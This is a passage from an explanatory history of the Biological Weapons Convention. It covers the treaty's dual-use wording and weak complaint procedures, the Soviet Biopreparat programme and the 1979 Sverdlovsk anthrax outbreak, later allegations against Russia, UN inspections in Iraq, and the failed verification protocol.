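The drafters had to write it this way because most of what goes into a biological weapon is dual use, meaning that it also has peaceful uses. Vaccine makers need to grow anthrax bacteria, and doctors studying an outbreak need samples of its cause. A complete ban on dangerous germs would have stopped medical research on them, and a list of banned germs would have gone out of date. Because the article covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", it applies to toxins made by chemists, which Meselson had worried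 about, and to engineered organisms that nobody could have made in 1972.

The disadvantage is that two laboratories can do identical work while only one of them breaks the law. A flask of anthrax in a vaccine institute is legal and a ton of it almost certainly is not, but the article does not set a limit. The test ban covers every nuclear explosion in the forbidden environments, whatever its purpose, so detecting one is enough to establish a breach. By contrast, a photograph of a fermenter, the vessel in which bacteria grow, reveals very little unless the fermenter's purpose is also known.

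Defensive work makes the line even harder to draw. To test a vaccine or a gas mask, scientists may need to produce the agent and spray it as an enemy would. American officials asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research at a meeting on 30 October 1969, before there was a treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon's order that November permitted work on offensive uses where it was necessary for defence. Article I does not mention research, so a country can study how to attack and claim, truthfully or not, that it only wants to protect itself.

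### Complaints that a permanent member can block

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also take a complaint, with all the evidence it has, to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then open an investigation that every member must cooperate with.

The five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), Britain, France and China, can each veto its decisions. In the 1970s either superpower could therefore block an investigation of itself or of an ally. A government must also submit evidence with its complaint, before any investigation begins. If that evidence comes from spies, showing it to the Council's fifteen members may expose the spies. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, give this as a likely reason why Britain and the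 United States later confronted Moscow in private instead of using the Convention's own procedures.

The help promised to victims has the same weakness. Article VII requires members to assist a country only if the Security Council decides that a violation has put that country in danger. In *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, Zanders (2018) counts the article among the Convention's more obscure provisions.

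Governments have rarely used these procedures. In 1997 Cuba asked for consultations after accusing an American crop-spraying plane of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. Cuba and the United States each presented evidence at a meeting with a British chairman, but nobody had the authority to carry out inspections. Twelve countries submitted opinions. Nine found that the evidence did not support the charge, while China and Vietnam thought no firm conclusion was possible.

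No country took a complaint to the Security Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

### Why the United States accepted a ban it could not verify

In the test ban talks, the Americans had held out for inspections because many of them believed that secret Soviet tests could shift the nuclear balance. Few people in the Nixon administration thought secret biological weapons posed a similar danger. The National Security Council staff wrote that they knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

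After the renunciation, Washington was also destroying its own weapons whatever happened in Geneva, so it was not trading them for Soviet restraint. By 1971 its choice was between a Soviet promise that nobody could check and no Soviet promise at all. The promise might at least discourage smaller countries from starting programmes, which was Meselson's main concern.

Insisting on inspections would probably have prevented any treaty. Some non-aligned countries wanted strict verification, but American officials thought the Soviet Union would refuse any inspections on its soil, as Cross and Klotz note. The Soviets suspected that inspectors would be spies. The same trade-off between transparency and security had ended the argument over underground tests, which the test ban left out because banning them would have required inspectors. The bioweapons negotiators could not solve the problem that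 way. Suresh adds that the United States did not want constraints on its own defensive research. Even willing governments would have had trouble designing useful inspections, since an inspector who found a fermenter full of bacteria would still have had to work out its purpose. Leonard accepted that the treaty was a "gentleman's agreement".

The United States regarded chemical weapons as a deterrent worth keeping, and it insisted that any ban on them be verified. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both routine and challenge inspections. Chemical plants, like biological ones, can serve civilian or military purposes, so technical difficulty alone cannot explain why the biological ban has no inspections. The United States was more willing to accept an unverified ban when it thought little depended on the other side's compliance.

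The staff had worked out how little biological weapons were worth to the United States and assumed that the Soviet government valued them about as little. Their reasoning was sound if this was true, but they had almost no evidence that it was. The summary of October 1969 described American intelligence on biological weapons as "necessarily very limited" and the threat as "undetectable".

The US government could not even be sure that its own agencies were complying. According to Wampler, a Senate committee found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small store of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's order.

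### How much the danger of an epidemic mattered

Nixon publicly justified his decision by citing the danger to everyone. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics. If this was his real reason, the Convention is a clear case of rivals giving up a weapon because it imposed a risk on everyone.

This fear is less prominent in the private record. When the National Security Council staff called the weapons "relatively uncontrollable", they meant that the effects of an attack might spread beyond the target, and they listed this among the reasons why the weapons had no clear military use. None of the main diseases in the American arsenal spreads easily from one person to another, although mosquitoes can carry the encephalitis virus. An anthrax attack could have killed people downwind in a neighbouring country,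 but it would not have started a pandemic. Nixon may have worried about epidemics more than his staff did. Meselson recalls hearing from Kissinger that the novel *The Andromeda Strain* made a big impression on the president, though this recollection is second-hand and decades old.

The United States could have given up biological weapons because they endangered the whole world or because they had little military value. These explanations are hard to separate because a weapon that can't be controlled is both dangerous to bystanders and less useful to an army. Nuclear weapons and toxins make the comparison easier. The United States kept nuclear weapons, which threatened the whole world but had great military value. It gave up toxins, which could not cause an epidemic and had little military value. In both cases, military value predicts the decision and danger to the world does not.

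In the example of the hundred countries, a state that loses more from an activity than it gains will stop without a treaty. The United States gave up biological weapons without one in 1969 and asked for nothing in return. The sceptical account of arms control fits this case much better than it fits the test ban, since neither superpower would give up atmospheric tests for good on its own. Cross and Klotz take the sceptical view of the Convention as a whole, arguing that renouncing a weapon with no practical value is easy and earns political goodwill.

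They support this with a survey by the researcher Seth Carus, who found 15 countries with known biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 2015 and eight more with probable or possible ones. Most of the known programmes were small and lasted only a few years. Carus concluded that only Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa had probably used such weapons since 1945, in assassinations and other small operations. He cautioned that information about most programmes is sparse.

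The sceptical account does less to explain why countries without programmes supported the ban. They had no arsenal to lose but could still be the victims of someone else's, and that danger may well have been their main reason to vote for it. The account also treats a weapon's usefulness as settled, when governments can change their minds about it. South Africa ratified the Convention in 1975, and in 1977 the defence scientist Jean de Villiers advised that biological warfare offered the country no advantage. He had earlier pointed out that long dry spells and strong sunlight would make airborne germs much less effective. But after the Soweto uprising of 1976 the apartheid government faced growing resistance at home and wanted ways to kill particular opponents without leaving a trace. In 1981 it set up a secret programme to make biological weapons for that purpose.

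## The Soviet biological weapons program under the Convention

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention, but it was already expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed. South Africa started its secret programme nine years after the Convention opened for signature.

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s some officials in the defence ministry thought the work was producing little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. American officials reached roughly the same conclusion about their own programme in 1969. But at the end of 1971 the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet and American delegations had submitted identical drafts of the Convention that August,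 and the signing was a few months away.

### What the biologists and the generals wanted

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision mainly to two men, a chemist and a general. The official records are still secret, so his account relies largely on interviews he and the researcher Milton Leitenberg conducted with former weapons scientists. He can date the decision only to between 1969 and 1971.

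The chemist was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted scientist in his thirties who became an adviser to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had banned the teaching of genetics and backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it. Meanwhile, American researchers were learning to move genes between organisms. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and in 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country's defence required biological weapons based on the new methods.

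Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that party leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas doesn't vouch for the remark, but several scientists he interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov cared little about weapons and a great deal about funding and influence. Other prominent scientists joined the appeal, including Viktor Zhdanov, who in 1958 had proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet military had already made smallpox into a weapon by the time he joined.

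The general was Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the existing programme since 1954. Some of his colleagues thought the programme useless, and he could now answer them by pointing to the possibility that the Americans would use genetic engineering for weapons. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, disliked military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry, so few people were in a position to object. A new department of the General Staff, the 15th Directorate, took over the programme.

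### A civilian organisation with a military purpose

The plan called for far more biologists and laboratories than the army could hide on its own bases. So in the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly reported to the 15th Directorate. The cover was believable because the Soviet Union had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and animal feed. About 15 percent of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was civilian.

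Biopreparat had five main centres and about 40 other facilities, including factories that could switch to making weapons in wartime. The military kept its own institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and laboratories under the ministries of health and agriculture also contributed. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later estimated the program's whole workforce at about 60,000, at least half of them in Biopreparat. That figure includes support staff and people who did civilian or defensive work, so many fewer people were developing weapons.

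In wartime, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). It never made anything like that amount. But no vaccine maker would need such a capacity, so an inspector able to establish it would have had strong evidence of a breach.

### Secrecy inside the state

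The programme had a separate cover story for each level of its staff. The public and most employees were told that an institute did medical research. Employees who needed to know more were told that it was developing defences against a germ attack. Only people with a special permit, called F clearance, were officially told that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for.

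The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the United States had a secret programme and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the Convention had entered into force, but left out Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Many Biopreparat scientists later said they had never heard of the treaty.

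Zilinskas writes that the programme was kept more secret than nuclear weapons, even among senior officials, because it was about to become illegal. Few members of the General Staff knew about it when the expansion began. As late as 1990, perhaps only four men knew its full extent: Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB, and Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo. Soviet diplomats could assure other countries that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons without knowing whether this was true.

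Foreign governments could do little to check whether the Soviet Union was complying. The superpowers had left inspectors out of the Convention, and satellites could show only the outsides of buildings. American intelligence suspected a few military sites, including one in Sverdlovsk. But according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, Western analysts had missed every sign that the Soviet Union was producing material for biological weapons until they heard about an accident.

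### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The military didn't tell local health officials what had caused the outbreak, although knowing might have helped them save more people. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported in October that a germ accident had killed thousands. Early in 1980 it added that there had been an explosion at a secret military base.

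American analysts went back to satellite photographs and intercepted messages from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the defence minister had visited. In March 1980, during the Convention's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet government to explain.

Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. The state news agency, TASS, called the American suspicions a plot to speed up the arms race. The meat story was somewhat plausible, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and veterinarians had reported deaths among animals before doctors reported any among people.

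The American explanation also had a weakness, because people had kept dying for almost two months, which seemed too long if they had all inhaled spores on the same day. Analysts therefore proposed that the first victims had inhaled spores from the base and that later ones had eaten meat from cattle infected by the same cloud. In 1980 an intelligence committee found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented, according to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*. It agreed that the accident had involved stocks of a biological weapon but saw too little evidence of current production. Scientists outside the government pointed out that the spores could also have come from defensive research, which the Convention allows.

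The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon's staff to give up germ weapons, to look at the evidence. He was sceptical. If some victims had eaten bad meat, there should have been cases of intestinal anthrax, and the American reports contained none. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual.

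In the 1980s, Meselson had further reason to doubt the intelligence agencies. The Reagan administration also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" on villages in South-East Asia. That charge proved unfounded, and Meselson helped show that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

*Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) describes Meselson's conversations with Soviet health officials. He told the US government that their story "seemed to hang together", although he wanted a fuller investigation. In April 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data at three meetings in the United States, and called the explanation that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak "completely plausible". The CIA was more skeptical. When asked why so many of the dead were men, the Soviet side had said that the head of a household got the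 largest portion of meat. Meselson nevertheless told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

He was holding the American accusation to a normal scientific standard, but nearly all the medical data came from the Soviet government, which was itself under suspicion and would not let outsiders into the city. A reviewer in that position can check whether an account is consistent, but can't easily tell whether someone has altered the evidence to make it consistent.

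### Matching the victims to the wind

Meselson could visit Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. He took a team there in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local pathologists had kept tissue slides from the autopsies, and these showed the damage between the lungs typical of inhaled anthrax. The team then interviewed survivors and relatives and used official lists to work out where each victim had been in early April 1979.

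*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line. The zone was parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the first people fell ill, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

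The study also resolved the problem of timing. Largely forgotten experiments from the 1950s had shown that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause disease, so a single release could account for two months of deaths without anyone having eaten infected meat. The intelligence agencies had been right about the source, but their account of the later deaths didn't fit the evidence, as Meselson had said.

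A later Russian critique objected that the wind at the city's airport had blown from the north in only 2 percent of that April's records. But 2 percent of a month is about 14 hours, and the study's explanation requires a north wind for only part of one day. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the Russian programme, said in 1998 that he had compared three explanations by computer and that sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute had scored highest.

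The map cannot show what the laboratory was doing. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that might have come from defensive research. American weapons veterans "hooted" at this figure and thought the release must have weighed pounds. Alibek later said Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale, and other insiders said maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Their testimony makes production much more likely than defensive research, whatever amount escaped.

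### Pasechnik defects and the West protests in private

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, became the first senior insider to defect to Britain. He described a huge network of institutes using genetic engineering to develop new weapons, and the British passed his account on to the Americans.

The Soviet response is unusually well documented because a Central Committee official, Vitaly Katayev, kept copies of the papers. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of several. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution under which Moscow would say it was looking into the Sverdlovsk accident and share a few facts with the Americans. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said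 before. On 11 January a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the proposal and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

Britain and the United States did not go public either. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989 and did not mention the subject. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors privately delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Their governments wanted Gorbachev's help with German reunification and were negotiating large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces with him. A public accusation could have strengthened his hardline opponents at home. It would also have given American senators a reason to reject any new treaty with a government that had been violating the Convention for 15 years.

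This restraint was fairly new. In the early 1980s, when the evidence was weak and relations were already bad, the Reagan administration began publicly accusing the Soviet Union of violating the Convention. By 1990 Western governments had a witness from inside the programme, but they also had far more to lose from a quarrel.

The day after the protest, Zaikov sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. Two days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, drove to see a monastery in Zagorsk, where the military also had its virus institute. On the way, Baker gave Shevardnadze a paper listing what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said "he didn't think it could be so", but promised to check.

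Shevardnadze answered in August, from notes that Zaikov's group had prepared: "We have no biological weapons." He later wrote in his memoirs that lying is "always unproductive". Alibek, who had helped draft the Soviet reply to the May protest, recalled taking the reply to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. By his account, Karpov said that he knew who Alibek was and that nothing in the reply was true.

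After long negotiations, British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. The Soviet side asked for visits in return, and in December 1991 Alibek joined a delegation to former weapons sites in the United States. He had believed the KGB's claims of a secret American programme. By his account, he saw no sign of one, and his superiors then wanted a report that said the opposite. He resigned, and in 1992 he defected to the United States, where he told officials that the Soviet programme had been even larger than they thought.

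### Yeltsin's admission and the visits that stopped

Boris Yeltsin, who became president of independent Russia in December 1991, had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the Americans had been right about both the accident and the programme. In April he signed a decree banning work that violated the Convention, and in May he repeated the admission in a newspaper interview. He said the KGB had admitted privately that "our military development was the cause". He also said he had understood that the military would shut the production site, but that it had moved the work elsewhere. When the interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, his first reason was that nobody had asked him about it.

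Yeltsin put a general from the chemical weapons programme in charge of enforcing the ban and never carried out his promise to dismiss the officers who had run the biological one. The declaration Russia sent to the United Nations that year omitted much of what the Americans and British already knew.

In September 1992, under pressure from the United States and Britain, Russia signed a joint statement with them. Russia confirmed that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention and promised to allow visits to its biological sites, including military ones. This was cooperative monitoring, in which the monitored state consents to checks. Visits to former Biopreparat institutes took place in 1993 and 1994, but Western experts never gained access to the military laboratories.

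The agreement failed partly because it was reciprocal. Russia could ask to see a site in the United States or Britain for every site that Western experts visited, and in 1994 its officials toured laboratories of the American drug company Pfizer. They then claimed to have found grounds for suspicion there too. Russia wanted agreement on detailed rules and definitions before it opened any military site, and it asked for access to American military medical laboratories around the world. The talks made no progress, and by 1996 Yeltsin had told President Bill Clinton to stop raising the matter.

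Reciprocity had seemed fair, and Russia might not have signed without it, but it let Russia, which had something to hide, bargain over each request. The Western governments could have insisted harder. They chose not to weaken Yeltsin, whom they considered preferable to any likely successor, just as they had protected Gorbachev. After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, the Russian government withdrew the admission, and it has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

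### Did the Soviet Union think the Americans were cheating too?

Soviet officials had some reason to distrust Nixon's renunciation. They were hiding a programme and could easily imagine that he was too. In August 1972 a delegation led by the Soviet health minister visited Fort Detrick, where the old weapons laboratories were becoming a cancer research centre, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. An American army journal had published an article in 1970 about weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, publishing such an article would have meant official approval, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same of the American one.

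The United States may also have encouraged the suspicion deliberately. During the 1960s, American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false information about chemical and biological weapons. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, reportedly passed on the claim that the United States had kept a secret biological programme after 1969. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". If the claim reached the Soviet leadership, American intelligence was telling them that the president's renunciation was false while other US officials were negotiating a treaty based on it.

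The dates fit, since the deception operation continued until mid-1971 and the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of that year. But none of the known Politburo papers mention the deception, and none of the former insiders whom researchers interviewed had heard of it. It could not have started the programme, which was already more than 40 years old. At most it helped Smirnov and Ovchinnikov win the argument for expansion, which they might have won anyway.

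Many scientists and junior officers probably believed that the Americans were cheating, but it is harder to believe that their leaders did. Zilinskas thinks that intelligence chiefs must have seen reports showing that the Americans had stopped. The treatment of Alibek's delegation in 1991 also suggests that the programme's managers needed an American threat more than they feared one. If fear had been their main motive, they should have welcomed evidence that the threat did not exist.

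### Interests at home and no penalty abroad

The interests of the people who ran the programme explain its survival better. Ovchinnikov and his colleagues got modern laboratories, Smirnov's department grew, and the defence industry acquired new institutes and factories. Secrecy kept out anyone who might have asked whether the weapons were worth having. In the American review of 1969, officials outside the US programme had been able to argue against it. That could not happen in Moscow, where most of their counterparts did not know the Soviet programme existed.

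The leadership also expected no punishment. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled that the military had opposed the Convention until it became clear there would be no international controls, and then saw no harm in signing. Even if someone found proof, the Soviet Union could veto a Security Council investigation.

The response to the exposure supports this calculation. The Soviet Union received a private protest, and Russia later received American money to give weapons scientists peaceful work. The payments were sensible, because unemployed weapons scientists might have gone to work for other governments, but they did little to deter cheating.

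Soviet behaviour did change when inspections became likely. By November 1986 negotiators were making progress on a chemical weapons treaty that would allow foreigners to visit suspicious sites, and the Politburo began to discuss how to get rid of the biological stockpile and the machines for filling munitions before inspectors arrived. The defence ministry obtained several extensions. It had removed most of this evidence by about 1991, but research on new weapons continued. The prospect of inspections under a different treaty therefore achieved more than the Convention had in its first decade, although it mainly affected things that inspectors would have recognised.

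### What the programme gained the Soviet Union

Nobody outside the Russian government knows exactly how the military meant to use the weapons. The scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had not seen any war plans and could only repeat what military colleagues had told them. One idea was to spread disease among Americans who survived a nuclear war so that the Soviet Union would recover first (also reported in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Another was to offset China's much larger population.

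The programme gave the Soviet Union very little it could use. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet government had to deny having biological weapons. The new engineered strains were ready only around 1990, too late to enter the stockpile. The country already had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and it is hard to think of a war in which biological weapons would have changed the outcome. The only people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. The one lasting benefit was to Soviet molecular biology, which the government could have funded openly.

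The sceptical account of arms control fits the American decision of 1969 much better than it fits the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union broke the ban for two decades even though biological weapons were about as redundant for it as for the United States. The American officials who accepted a treaty without inspections had assumed that Moscow would judge the weapons' value as they had. Whether a country keeps a weapon depends less on its usefulness to the country than on its usefulness to whoever controls the decision, and in the Soviet Union that was a small group whose careers depended on the programme.

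The programme was also a greater danger to the rest of the world than the American one had been. Unlike the main diseases in the American arsenal, the smallpox and pneumonic plague in the Soviet one spread easily between people. The Soviet planners apparently gave some thought to their own safety. Most Soviet citizens had been vaccinated against smallpox, and some of the scientists thought that a weapon for use against neighbouring China must not spread from person to person. But a smallpox epidemic in North America would have reached countries that had no part in the Cold War, and one started by an accident at a Soviet laboratory might have done so too. The anthrax that escaped in Sverdlovsk did not spread from its victims to other people.

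### Current allegations against Russia

The U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) concludes that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and that it absorbed the Soviet programme without dismantling it. The report cites expensive renovations at the military virus institute in Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and annual declarations that have never mentioned any of the military sites. In May 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on Russian organisations that it linked to chemical and biological weapons. The U.S. and Russian governments did not discuss the issue that year.

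Russia rejects these findings. In 2021 its Foreign Ministry called an earlier edition "information noise" and said it contained no conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Russian International Affairs Council's 2026 article *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* complains of double standards, pointing out that the United States left secret biodefence projects, including a reconstruction of a Soviet germ bomb and a mock anthrax factory, out of its own declarations. The United States considered both projects defensive, but other countries had only its assurance that they were.

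Russia also makes accusations about military work at laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence declassified papers on more than 120 foreign laboratories that had received American money, over 40 of them in Ukraine. Russia's Defence Ministry said the papers proved its claims, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The papers reportedly include a map of laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases. Public health laboratories also study these diseases, so the map does not show a violation. In October a Russian official told a UN General Assembly committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers, according to Kashevarova.

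The public evidence against Russia is stronger than this but still incomplete. The Russian government denies a programme that a previous president admitted, and it has kept foreigners out of the military institutes ever since. This justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that the institutes are making weapons today. A renovated virus laboratory could also be defensive, and the State Department has not published the intelligence behind its conclusion.

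In the autumn of 2026 a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of an unidentified infection. Russian officials ruled out pneumonic plague and any breach of safety rules but did not name the cause (The Straits Times, *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery*, 2026). The United States warned Moscow that withholding the details went against its international health obligations (Political Wire, *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death*, 2026). Russia's plague institutes exist to prevent outbreaks, but they also supported the Soviet weapons programme, a biodefence expert told Young (*Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, 2026). Nothing made public connects the death with weapons. The World Health Organization asked Russia for more information. The Convention gave no foreign government the right to send investigators.

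## Attempts to add inspections: Iraq, the failed protocol and the talks of 2022 to 2026

Foreign inspectors have had sweeping rights to search an unwilling country for biological weapons only once, in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Even with those rights, they needed about four years to establish what the government had done.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had signed the Convention in 1972 but had not ratified it. In August 1990 it invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its biological weapons, along with its chemical and nuclear ones, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, fly over the country, take samples, copy documents, question staff and install cameras. Iraq could not freely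 sell its oil until the Council was satisfied.

Iraq at first denied having had a biological weapons programme. When the first biological inspection team arrived in August 1991, officials admitted to a small research project. That autumn inspectors visited Al Hakam, an isolated plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, which Iraq described as an animal-feed factory. Its heavy security and widely spaced buildings seemed odd for a feed factory, but its equipment also had civilian uses. The inspectors left without proof of weapons work, although Iraq had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin there.

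The proof in Iraq came mainly from paperwork. Inspectors at nuclear and chemical plants can compare the material going in with what comes out. Guthrie (2025), whose daily reports cover the Convention's meetings, notes that this is hard in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. A few grams of bacteria can become tons, so weighing them at the start proves little. UNSCOM's biologists instead tallied the nutrients used to grow the bacteria.

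Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to culture bacteria, in 1988 alone. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this would have lasted them nearly two centuries, but the medium keeps for only a few years. It had also come in large drums rather than the small bottles hospitals buy. Iraq could not account for some 17 tons and blamed rioters for destroying part of it.

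In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used the missing medium to make weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials quickly led inspectors to crates of documents on a farm, said that Kamel had hidden them, and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

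The inspectors had worked out that Iraq was producing the agents before anyone defected, but they learned of the weapons only after the defection. The right to enter buildings helped less than might be expected, since inspectors had walked through the main factory in 1991 without establishing what it was for. Tracing purchases of growth medium did work, but it suited a country like Iraq, which had little biotechnology of its own and had to buy the medium abroad. In a country with a large drug industry, 17 missing tons might pass unnoticed.

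Inspectors found it even harder to establish that the programme had ended. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, with no outsiders watching and few records. UNSCOM could not confirm how much had been destroyed, and it left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A new UN team returned in November 2002 and found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, partly because they believed Iraq had one. An American-led search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and found no direct evidence of weapons work after 1996.

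Inspections seem to have kept Iraq from resuming production of biological weapons while inspectors were in the country, though UNSCOM could not prove this at the time. Iraq had kept Al Hakam and some of its experts after the war, evidently hoping to start again. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of the plant.

No undefeated country is likely to accept such access. Iraq submitted because it had lost a war and wanted an end to the embargo, and it still hid documents and turned inspectors away. The Security Council set these terms, and its five permanent members could veto similar ones for themselves. The inspections also confirmed an old Soviet fear of spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military.

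### Data exchanges and the experts' list

Members of the Convention had meanwhile begun exchanging information voluntarily. At a review conference in 1986 they agreed to send each other yearly reports on their highest-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine factories, defensive research and past weapons programmes. Diplomats call these reports confidence-building measures.

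For years most members sent no reports. By 9 December 2025 Guthrie had counted 117 reports for that year, the sixth record in a row, but only about five in eight members had taken part. Some delegations consider the exchange wholly voluntary, while others think the members' agreement created a political duty to take part. Bhutan said that small states mostly lacked the staff to compile the reports.

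Nobody checks whether the reports are true. The Soviet Union submitted them from the start without mentioning its secret programme. Honest reports may reassure neighbouring countries, and governments can compare false ones with their own intelligence, but they can't detect a violation from the reports alone.

The 1991 conference also asked government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. Their study, known as VEREX, identified 21 potential measures. Some, such as satellite pictures and reviews of scientific publications, could be carried out from a distance, while others required inspectors on site to interview staff, audit records or take samples. In September 1993 the experts concluded that some of these measures would strengthen the Convention, especially in combination, though none would be enough alone. According to Guthrie, nobody has examined the technical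 questions as thoroughly since.

### What the protocol would have required

On the strength of the VEREX study, members opened negotiations in January 1995 on a protocol, an additional treaty that would bind the countries that joined it. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It set up an international organisation to run three kinds of check:

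- **Declarations.** Each country would report every year on its main biodefence work, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites that could be useful for making weapons.
- **Visits.** Small teams would visit declared sites chosen at random, with about two weeks' notice and for a couple of days. The host would decide how much to show them. The organisation could also arrange visits to clear up doubts about a declaration.
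- **Investigations.** A country could ask for an inquiry into a suspected attack or a suspicious laboratory, including an undeclared one.

Under the failed protocol, a country that wanted a laboratory investigated would have needed the support of a majority of the organisation's executive council. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. But the protocol would not have given permanent members of the Security Council the veto they have under the Biological Weapons Convention.

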